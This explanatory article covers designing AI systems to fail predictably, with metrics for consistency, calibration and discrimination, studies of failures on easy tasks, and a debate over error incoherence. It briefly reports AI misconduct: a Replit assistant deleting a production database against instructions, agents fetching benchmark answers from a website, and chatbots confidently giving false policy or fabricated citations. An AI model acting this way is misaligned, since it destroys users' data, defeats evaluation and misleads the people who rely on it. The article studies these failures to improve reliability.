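# Designing AI systems to fail predictably, explain their reasoning and escalate to humans

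## What it means to fail predictably

Designing AI systems to fail predictably is an approach to safety that assumes errors will happen and aims to help people foresee which cases will go wrong, notice errors when they occur and keep the damage small. Most current work concerns language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. An agent is an AI system, today usually a language model, that produces text and also uses tools to take actions such as running code or issuing a refund.

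Suppose two agents each decide 100 refund requests and get 90 right. The first agent's errors are all on the ten requests in a foreign currency, so a clerk who knows this can catch every error by checking those ten. The second agent's errors are scattered through the batch with nothing to mark them. A clerk who checks ten requests at random will find one error on average, and about one time in three will find none. To be sure of catching all ten errors, the clerk has to check all 100 requests.

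The clerk saves work only if they can recognise in advance the class of requests the agent gets wrong. An agent might fail on the same ten requests every time it runs the batch, but if those ten have nothing in common, rerunning the batch reveals the errors without helping the clerk predict which of next week's requests will fail. The class also has to be narrow. If the agent errs on ten of forty foreign-currency requests, the clerk has to check all forty to catch the errors.

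*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly contrasts models of equal accuracy. It argues that people may tolerate unpredictable failures on one task in ten from an assistant, but not from a system that works on its own. A person reviews an assistant's output before it takes effect, but an unattended agent's errors take effect without review.

### What a success rate leaves out

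The two refund agents differ in when they fail. A success rate does not show when failures happen, why they happen, whether anyone notices them or how bad the results are.

Rabanser and colleagues describe a customer who asked Air Canada's customer-service chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Nothing in the answer signalled doubt, so he bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral and discovered the mistake only when the airline refused the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay damages.

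Knowing why a system failed helps people predict its next failure. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, describes image-recognition models that rely on a picture's background, and so label dogs in snow as wolves and fail to identify cows on a beach. Someone who knows this can expect trouble with other animals in unusual places, which they couldn't predict from the error rate alone.

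Rabanser and colleagues illustrate severity with two hypothetical file-management agents, both 80% accurate. One occasionally misnames a folder. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to reconstruct.

A failure is *predictable* if a user or the system itself could have foreseen that it would happen, what kind of failure it would be or how severe it would be. It is *legible* if people can notice it, understand it and trace it to a cause. A failure can have one property without the other. The clerk can predict the foreign-currency errors, but a customer who receives a slightly wrong sum in unfamiliar money may never notice. A program that crashes with a clear error message fails legibly even if nobody predicted the crash.

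The time horizon, a much-quoted measure of AI progress, is also an average. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the independent evaluator METR, defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs each agent on more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve of success probability against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

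One of the measure's main developers argues in a note from METR (2026) that a task shorter than a model's horizon is not necessarily safe to hand over, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, according to the note.

Length is also a rough guide to which tasks will fail. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A better description of the tasks might identify the consistent failures beforehand, but it could not predict whether a given attempt at one of the mixed tasks would succeed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation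 and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with human completion time between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range a user can infer very little about the risk of failure from a task's length.

### What safety engineering contributes

Engineers of aircraft, railways and reactors have long worked with parts that eventually fail, and they distinguish a failure from what leads up to it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Many errors never affect the system's external behavior, which gives designers a chance to intervene after a fault occurs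 but before it causes harm. By one of the paper's definitions, a dependable system can avoid failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". This definition tolerates some failures, provided someone has decided what frequency and severity are acceptable.

To make that decision, engineers analyse failures before they happen. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component can fail and traces how each failure would affect the whole system. Fault tree analysis starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. *Planning for Mistakes* applies both to a driverless train that might close its door on a passenger. For this to happen, the camera model must miss the passenger and the door's pressure sensor must also fail, or an operator must have switched the safety systems off. The fault tree also shows that the door could close if the software that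 reads the sensor crashes. The remedy is to change the default so that the door cannot close while that software is unresponsive. Engineers assume that the camera model will eventually miss a passenger, so they don't have to predict when.

Such analysis lets engineers set a limit on harm independently of the overall fault rate. The US aviation regulator has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Small faults can be far more common without making an aircraft unsafe.

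Engineers also plan what a system does after a fault. Under *graceful degradation*, it loses some function in a controlled way. For example, a train whose laser ranging sensor fails can continue on cameras alone, at lower speed and with more distance to possible obstacles. A *fail-safe* system stops in a safe state, where the risk is acceptably low. A *fail-operational* system keeps working because stopping would be dangerous, as it would be for an aircraft's flight controls in mid-air. Fail-operational designs usually carry a spare, such as a second door camera on a train that can take over when the first one fails. Usage varies, and *Planning for Mistakes* treats "fail-safe" as another name for graceful degradation.

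Whether an AI agent should stop or continue depends on how much harm stopping would do. An agent that drafts emails can safely stop at any time, but one that is halfway through moving a company's records between databases may do more damage by stopping than by finishing.

### Why learned systems fit these ideas poorly

These methods work only if engineers can define correct service and detect departures from it. Engineers can do both fairly well for train doors, but neither for general-purpose AI models.

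Avižienis and colleagues allowed for failures in which a system meets its specification but the specification describes its function inadequately. But a chatbot that people use to plan holidays, summarise contracts and write software has hardly any specification to meet. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the main obstacles to applying established methods to AI. Its own broad definition covers unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and even correct answers that follow from invalid reasoning. A developer who counted only wrong final answers would report higher reliability from the same runs.

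A language model's errors are hard to detect because they look like its good answers. An invented reference has an author, a title and a year like any other, whereas a dead camera sends no picture. Pan and colleagues mention a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which cited works that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a court. They also describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, yet no single component appears to have broken.

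A common safeguard is to have a second component check the first. *Planning for Mistakes* points out that if a checker could recognise wrong predictions directly, there might be no need for the model. Checkers therefore tend to use indirect evidence, such as a motion sensor that detects when a train leans dangerously in a curve. There is no such instrument for checking an answer about fare rules, though looking up the policy itself comes close.

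Spares also help less with AI models than with mechanical parts. Steel axles break largely independently of one another, so a second axle adds protection. Two copies of a model generally fail on the same inputs, and even models trained separately on the same data tend to share mistakes. Adding a spare, the usual route to fail-operational design, is therefore less effective unless the spare uses substantially different evidence, as radar does beside a camera.

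The textbook advises designers to treat every prediction as possibly wrong and to assume that they cannot accurately anticipate how mistakes will be distributed. This is a prudent rule for building the equipment around a model, but it goes too far as a claim about what anyone can know. In one of the chapter's own examples, an obstacle detector has 99.99% average accuracy but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users, a failure that an operator can foresee after discovering the pattern.

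### The argument for predictable AI

In 2026 Zhou, Casares and colleagues turned this possibility into a research programme in *Predictable artificial intelligence*. They distinguish three goals. A *provably* valid system is correct on every input, which is out of reach for general-purpose AI. A *probably* valid system is correct on average, which is the usual aim in machine learning. A *predictably* valid system may fail often, but someone can tell in advance which cases it will fail on. "Valid" here covers whatever matters in the application, including correctness and safety.

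One illustration uses six self-driving systems, each valid in 62.5% of conditions, which vary by how winding the road is and how thick the fog is. One system's failures depend only on the bends, another's only on the fog, and two more systems' failures depend on both in a simple way. The failures of the last two follow no simple rule based on either feature. A passenger who looks at the map and the weather can judge when to use the first four systems, even though they are valid no more often than the other two.

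A passenger needs to predict only whether the car will arrive safely, not every turn it will make. This is easier than predicting the system's behaviour. A prediction also differs from an explanation, which usually comes after the event. The prediction can come from a person, the system's own confidence, or a separate model, called an *assessor*, that learns from past successes and failures.

Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the smallest average penalty that any available predictor can achieve:

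Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is the task, s the system and u the user; V is validity, and v is the observed validity. The forecast is p̂, F is the family of predictors considered, and S is a penalty such as the squared gap between forecast and outcome. In the refund example, a predictor that is given the currency forecasts 0 for the first agent's ten foreign requests and 1 for the rest, so its penalty is zero. For the second agent, the best forecast is 0.9 every time, with a penalty of 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09. A predictor that is not given the currency also has a penalty of at least 0.09 on the first agent. Predictability therefore depends on the observer and the information the observer has.

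An early experiment suggests that predicting failures can prevent many of them while losing few correct answers. Zhou and colleagues report that an assessor estimated the chance of success on data-formatting tasks before each of four versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, ran. Refusing every task with an estimated chance below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. People do worse when left to their own judgement. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux that Zhou and colleagues describe, one mistake on a question that seemed easy made participants distrust an AI system, and one success on a hard question made them trust it too much.

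Predictability alone is not enough, as the paper concedes, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Simple behaviour does not guarantee predictable failures either. A program that sends every customer complaint to the same department is easy to understand, but predicting which complaints it will misdirect requires working out where each one belongs, which is the problem the program was meant to solve.

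The paper's boldest claim is that predictability should take priority over performance, which is true only when errors are bad enough compared with the effort of checking. Suppose a third refund agent makes three scattered errors in 100 cases. The clerk can accept the three errors or check everything. Using the first agent and making ten checks is better once an error costs more than about three and a third checks. The more accurate agent may well be the better choice for refunds of a few dollars, but the predictable one is almost certainly better when an error means deleted records. Rabanser and colleagues consider the related objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept it for a model that is always right, but reply that current models are far from that on realistic tasks.

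### How the properties depend on one another

Predicting a failure is useful only if it changes what happens next. Suppose the refund agent gives each decision a confidence score, which is its estimate of the chance that the decision is right. The scores should have good *calibration*, meaning that decisions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They also need *discrimination*, meaning that right decisions score higher than wrong ones. In the opening example, an agent that gives every decision 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the clerk choose which requests to check.

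When confidence is low, the agent can *abstain*, which means declining to answer, whether or not anyone else takes the case. It can ask a *clarifying question*, such as which of two bookings the customer means, and then continue the task itself. Or it can *escalate*, passing the decision to a human *reviewer*; the machine-learning literature often calls this deferral. High stakes can also trigger escalation. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that may not process a refund above $500 without a supervisor, however confident it is. Pan and colleagues count abstention and escalation as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported, whereas a test that rewards only finished tasks would record both as failures.

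The reviewer may not answer until the next morning. Until then, the agent can follow a *cautious default*, which is the action a system takes to limit harm when it is in doubt and has no further instructions. Here the agent might hold the money and tell the customer that a person will reply. If it instead paid out after half an hour without an answer, doubtful claims would be paid without review whenever the reviewer was busy.

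Once the reviewer opens the case, an explanation can direct them to the doubtful point. The obvious explanation to use is the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It helps only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it states the factors that produced the decision. If the agent misread the currency but its trace discusses the ticket class, the reviewer may check the ticket class, find no error and approve the refund. Accepting an AI's output when it is wrong is called *overreliance*, and *automation bias* is the tendency that leads people to do it. Overreliance becomes more likely if the system is poor at telling doubtful decisions from sound ones at the earlier stage of choosing cases for review. The reviewer's queue then fills with sound decisions, and *Planning for Mistakes* warns that people who receive too many prompts begin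 to click them away.

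## How predictability of failure is measured, and what the tests show

Choosing the right cases for review depends on whether a system can distinguish its doubtful decisions from its sound ones, and researchers can measure this ability. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University surveyed how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car making judge reliability, and found four concerns that recur under different names. *Consistency* is whether a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. *Robustness* is whether it keeps working when conditions change. *Predictability*, in the group's narrower sense, is whether the system's stated confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. *Safety* covers how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

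The group turned these concerns into twelve metrics and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two sets of test tasks. The first set was 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. People typically answer more than 90% of GAIA questions correctly. The second set, from τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a booking database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. The Princeton group used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24.

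Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers set the model's temperature to zero to minimize randomness in its choice of words. They also ran the tasks with instructions reworded to include typos and abbreviations like those of real users, with tools that sometimes failed, and with data in changed formats, such as "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00". After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

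### How the scores work

Outcome consistency compares the results of repeated runs:

C_out = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

Outcome consistency on a task is scored as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Over five runs, five successes score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent can therefore be highly consistent by failing every time. In the GAIA table on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the least accurate agent is right 12.9% of the time but ties for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84.

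An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, the researchers had divided the sample variance, which estimates the spread of a larger population, by p̂(1 − p̂). With five runs, this ratio is 1.25 for any mixed task, which made the score negative, and the software clipped it to zero. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored the same as one with three. Readers of the preprint noticed the mistake, and the version in the proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference, corrects it.

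The other consistency metrics compare the kinds of action an agent takes, their order, and the time and money it uses. High scores are not always desirable. As the group acknowledges, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use.

Three metrics concern confidence. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It reports 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right, and it reports 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 24 right. The calibration score groups tasks by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate:

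P_cal = 1 − Σ_b (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Group b has n_b of the N tasks, an average confidence of c̄_b and a success rate of ȳ_b. The example agent's average confidence is 15 percentage points above its success rate in the larger group and equal to it in the smaller one, so it scores 1 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.91.

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Princeton's *Methodology* page counts ties as half:

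P_AUROC = (pairs in which the success has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of a success and a failure

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The example agent's 69 successes and 31 failures form 2,139 pairs of one success and one failure. Confidence is higher for the success in 720 pairs and tied in 1,059, which gives a score of 0.58 when each tie counts as half. Although the agent is well calibrated, its confidence is not much help to someone deciding what to check.

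The Brier score is based on the squared gap between confidence c_i and outcome y_i, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

P_Brier = 1 − (1/N) × Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

The example agent scores 0.78. Rabanser and colleagues use this score as their headline measure of predictability because it rewards both calibration and discrimination. But it also rewards accuracy. An agent that succeeds on a share *a* of its tasks and reports confidence *a* every time scores 1 − a(1 − a), which is 0.79 at 69% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%. At equal accuracy, this agent scores slightly higher than the example agent, even though its constant confidence gives no hint of which tasks went wrong. The predictability score can therefore rise solely because accuracy improved.

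Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a ceiling of 1. Safety combines the frequency and severity of rule violations:

R_Saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp) × (1 − S_harm)

S_comp is the share of tasks without a violation. S_harm is 1 minus the average severity among tasks with a violation. A language model acting as judge rates severity as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). Suppose an agent breaks a rule on four tasks in 100, three times with low severity and once with high. The average severity is 0.44 and the safety score is about 0.98. Seven low-severity violations alone would give the same score, so the safety score can hide a rare disaster. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the mean of consistency, predictability and robustness, because averaging can hide rare disasters there too.

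### Results for 15 agents

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Averaged over both benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The range of reliability scores is narrow partly because robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, was at least 0.84 for every agent and had little room to rise. The best agent was 0.13 short of a perfect reliability score, less than half the worst agent's shortfall of 0.31.

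Consistency remained low, with outcome consistency on GAIA ranging from 0.58 to 0.84. With five runs per task, even an agent scoring 0.84 had mixed results on between a sixth and a quarter of the questions. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

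Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but from a low base. For most models, sorting the τ-bench results by confidence was no better than sorting them at random. These estimates are rough because an agent that is right 80% of the time fails only about five of the 26 tasks in each run.

On GAIA, discrimination hardly improved, and some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. The most accurate agent in Princeton's GAIA table answered 79.2% of questions correctly but had the lowest discrimination, 0.57, while an agent that answered only 33.2% correctly had a discrimination of 0.80. The flat report described above is a modest standard, but only two of the 15 agents clearly beat it on the Brier score. The most accurate agent had a Brier score of 0.80 and would have scored about 0.84 by reporting 79% every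 time. A user who knew this agent's average success rate would have predicted its results better from that rate than from its confidence ratings taken at face value.

Agents coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but rewording the tasks still caused problems for many of them. The tool failures were mild because the test software retried each failed call up to three times. It injected faults into 20% of calls, but judging by the published code, only about 2% failed permanently. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's customer-service tasks allow only a few valid sequences of actions, whereas an agent that misreads one of GAIA's open-ended questions can start an entirely different search.

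The newest models broke rules less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. The researchers also argue that their metrics could have given early warning of known incidents, such as when an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to touch it. They made this judgement in hindsight by matching the incidents to metrics, and did not test the products involved.

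Flaws in the tests can distort all these measurements. An agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the group dropped the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. On GAIA, the researchers found that in many cases agents went straight to a website that hosts the answers, so they blocked such sites for the final version.

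In late November 2026 the tracker still covered the same 15 models, of which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 were the newest. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The best evidence on later models comes from tests of tasks that people find easy.

### Failures on easy tasks

Without a confidence score, people tend to judge whether an AI will succeed by how hard the task looks. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether this works. They examined 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM project. The tasks were additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a list, with 15 wordings for each type. The researchers surveyed people's expectations to create a difficulty scale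 from 0 to 100. They sorted the models' replies into correct, incorrect and *avoidant*, which included refusals, evasions and text that did not answer the question.

On average, models gave fewer correct answers as tasks became harder for humans, but human difficulty generally did not identify a range of tasks easy enough to trust the models with. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% correct even on the easiest tasks. The clearest exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe how a model that can add 50-digit numbers may fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed when the user types "3913 + 92 =".

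Models avoided answering less often as developers made them larger and trained them to follow instructions. Early models often produced text that was clearly not an answer. GPT-4 almost always answered, even when it was wrong, and models were not much more likely to decline difficult questions than easy ones. The newer models were right more often and less sensitive to wording, but users had lost a warning sign because more of the models' failures now looked like answers.

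Zhou and colleagues also asked people to mark the models' answers. At most levels of difficulty, it was not rare for people to accept a wrong answer as correct. Easy additions and many anagrams were the exceptions, because anyone can check them quickly. Most participants were not experts, and the study left out models that reason at length or use tools.

Reasoning models did not immediately solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues later collected informal examples of similar faults in OpenAI's o1-preview and other models from 2024. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind rewrote well-known puzzles to make the answers trivial, and found that models did not necessarily do better on the easier versions.

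Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 more recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and several versions of Gemini 4. Their 544 questions are simple ones, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that require the same skill but differ in details. Each model answered every question six times. If c of n answers to a question are correct, the chance that k answers drawn at random are all correct is:

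pass^k = c/n × (c − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1)

If five of a question's six answers are correct and k = 4, the question's value is 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/3. A family's score is the product of the values for its four questions, so one wrong answer among 24 lowers the score from 1 to 1/3.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this strict measure, at 92.4%, and answered 97.8% of single attempts correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored lowest, with 18.6% on families and 68.7% on single attempts. On average, about half of the models' shortfall came from questions they got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions they got right only some of the time.

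These scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong. People would not meet the standard either. Human raters were right 90.8% of the time on the questions they tried from the final set, and someone with that accuracy whose errors were random would get 16 answers in a row right only about one time in five.

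The pattern of failures matters more for prediction than their number. People did worst on mathematical and verbal reasoning and best on images, while the models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on images (83%). Human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types of task. This correlation may not hold for tasks in general, because the two groups answered overlapping but different sets of questions and the researchers had selected for model failures.

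*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for 160 problems that involve finding the most likely explanation for something. People were right 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, and 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three quarters got right. A person's sense of difficulty may predict model failures fairly well within one type of reasoning problem, but poorly across different types, such as reading a chart and solving an equation.

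A model's success on one question was also a weak guide to how it would do on similar ones. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four similar questions, it usually failed on only one of them and answered the other three correctly all six times. A model that lacked the skill being tested would tend to fail several. Different models, however, tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Another model's failure on a question may therefore be a better guide to whether a model will fail it than that model's own success on a similar question.

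Models' own difficulty ratings do not reliably predict when they will fail. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment with a graduate economics exam in which models correctly identified the very hardest tasks, but below that level their ratings barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring to a problem lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 13 percentage points on average, and the drop was largest on problems the models had rated as easy.

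### Systematic and random errors

Some of the failures in Kelly and colleagues' test recur every time and others come and go. Statisticians describe this difference in terms of bias and variance, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply the same terms to AI errors. Bias is the error in a model's average answer to a question, and variance is the scatter of its answers from run to run. The share of error that comes from variance is what they call *error incoherence*:

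Error = Bias² + Variance

Error incoherence = total variance / total error

Suppose a model writes a program many times, and 80% of the versions pass a certain test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is 0.8, so the squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the total error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, so the incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8. If every version fails the test, all the error is bias and the incoherence is 0.

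The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually running each question at least 30 times. Incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the team also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. Random error made up a markedly larger share of total error in the longer runs, although accuracy was about the same.

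Unlike reasoning that happened to run long, a higher reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model but Sonnet 4. Kelly and colleagues likewise found that a higher reasoning setting raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on whole families from 63.1% to 80.5%. Nearly all the improvement was on text and symbolic tasks, and its score on images rose by only about three points.

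The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, random error made up a smaller share of larger models' total error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so a greater share of the remaining error was random.

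### Objections to the "hot mess" study

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics objected that the word "incoherence" suggested far more than the researchers had measured. A model that was right almost all the time would count as highly incoherent if its variance was very small but its bias was even smaller, while a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as coherent. One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and said the team had studied only how consistent errors are across repeated runs. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* also changed. The version listed for the ICLR conference describes the models themselves as becoming more incoherent with longer reasoning, while the later version refers to their failures.

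Critics also accused the team of emphasising model size selectively, because in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. An author replied that the overall result depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings. Those two settings, the imitation experiment and a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals and organisations by intelligence and coherence, are weak evidence about working language models. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence inconsistent.

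The finding on reasoning length is more robust, but its cause is disputed. One critic suggested that a long chain of plausible reasoning can support more of the available answers than a short one can, in which case the effect would come from the questions rather than the models. Another called the result trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes, but more mistakes do not necessarily mean a larger share of random error. If the program in the example above passed its test in 60% of runs instead of 80%, it would fail more often, yet its incoherence would drop from 0.8 to 0.6. Over a whole set of tests, the share can rise or fall as mistakes increase.

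The disagreement over superintelligence is harder to settle. Critics argued that a small model's mistakes come from lack of ability and are no evidence of whether a far more capable system would pursue a harmful goal. The author answered that measured trends are probably a better guide than thought experiments. By the team's own account, a system could still consistently pursue a badly chosen goal if its developers trained it to.

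### Which errors people can foresee, and which they can average away

A systematic error is easier to foresee than a random one. When a model fails a task every time, anyone who has recorded those failures can confidently forecast the next one, and comparing several such tasks may reveal what they have in common. When a model succeeds 80% of the time, the best possible forecast is 0.8. The average squared penalty for that forecast equals the variance of the outcome, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and knowing more about the task cannot reduce it.

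Outcome consistency gives the size of this unavoidable penalty, because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). The most accurate agent on GAIA had a consistency of 0.84, which corresponds to an average variance of 0.04, or about 0.05 after adjusting for having only five runs. Its confidence ratings incurred a penalty of 0.20, so a forecaster who knew the agent's success rate on each question could have avoided about three quarters of the penalty. For this agent, not knowing which questions the agent tends to fail limits prediction more than randomness between runs does.

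Random errors are easier to reduce than systematic ones because averaging answers cancels errors that point in different directions, but not an error that every answer shares. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and averaged the probabilities it assigned to the options over groups of up to 32 answers. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the group size, while the bias stayed the same.

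A majority vote has a similar effect on decisions that are either right or wrong. If each attempt is independent and has an 80% chance of being right, the majority of five attempts is right 94% of the time. If each attempt has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 32% of the time. Voting therefore makes results more predictable on both easy and hard cases, but it also makes failure more common on the hard ones.

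Repeating a task multiplies the computation it requires, and the repeated runs have to come before any irreversible action. For example, an agent can draft a refund decision five times and compare the drafts before it pays the customer.

### Whether greater capability would be enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that general progress would make separate work on reliability unnecessary only if it produced a model that is always right. They compare this to fairness. A perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly fair, since no group suffers more errors than another, but that doesn't help with the imperfect classifiers people actually use. They expect agents to remain imperfect on realistic tests for the foreseeable future, partly because researchers keep making the tests harder. Meanwhile, they argue, developers can correct or guard against failures on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks,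 but not failures that change with every run.

On consistency, the newer evidence supports the objection more than this answer implies. Ranking Kelly and colleagues' 18 models by single-attempt accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by reliability on whole families, with only two pairs of neighbours swapping places. Some agreement is inevitable because both scores come from the same answers. Still, a buyer who wanted the most consistent model for short tasks of this kind could have chosen correctly using accuracy alone.

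Discrimination, an agent's ability to separate its successes from its failures, did not follow accuracy in the same way. Higher accuracy means fewer errors, but it does not make the remaining ones easier to find. On GAIA, the most accurate agent was the worst at discrimination. The Princeton group has not yet published results for the models that have since overtaken that agent.

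## Estimating confidence and declining to answer

The agents in the Princeton tests rated their own confidence after each task. Developers can also estimate the chance of an error from the probabilities a model computes as it writes, from the agreement between repeated answers, or from the model's internal activity. A system with a usable estimate can answer when confidence is above a cut-off and decline otherwise.

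### Ways to estimate confidence

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Averaging the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a confidence score. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway, but it requires access to them. The score also reflects wording, not just truth. For example, a model may split its probability between "30 September" and "September 30", so that both get a low score even though the date is right.

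Token probabilities become less informative after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared models from five families before and after post-training, on the same 22,267 factual questions. Before post-training, each model gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with high confidence. Afterwards the number was 10 to 35 times higher, reaching 1,768 in Qwen3-8B. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from under 2 percentage points to 26.

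Asking a model to state its confidence works with any model and adds only a few tokens. But the model generates that number as text, and training that rewards only correct answers does not tie it to the model's success rate. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the reply "true" as the score. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that this score is not a probability of being correct until someone recalibrates it on questions with known answers. If answers that score 90% are right 70% of the time, the recalibrated system reports 70%. Recalibration corrects the scores but generally doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

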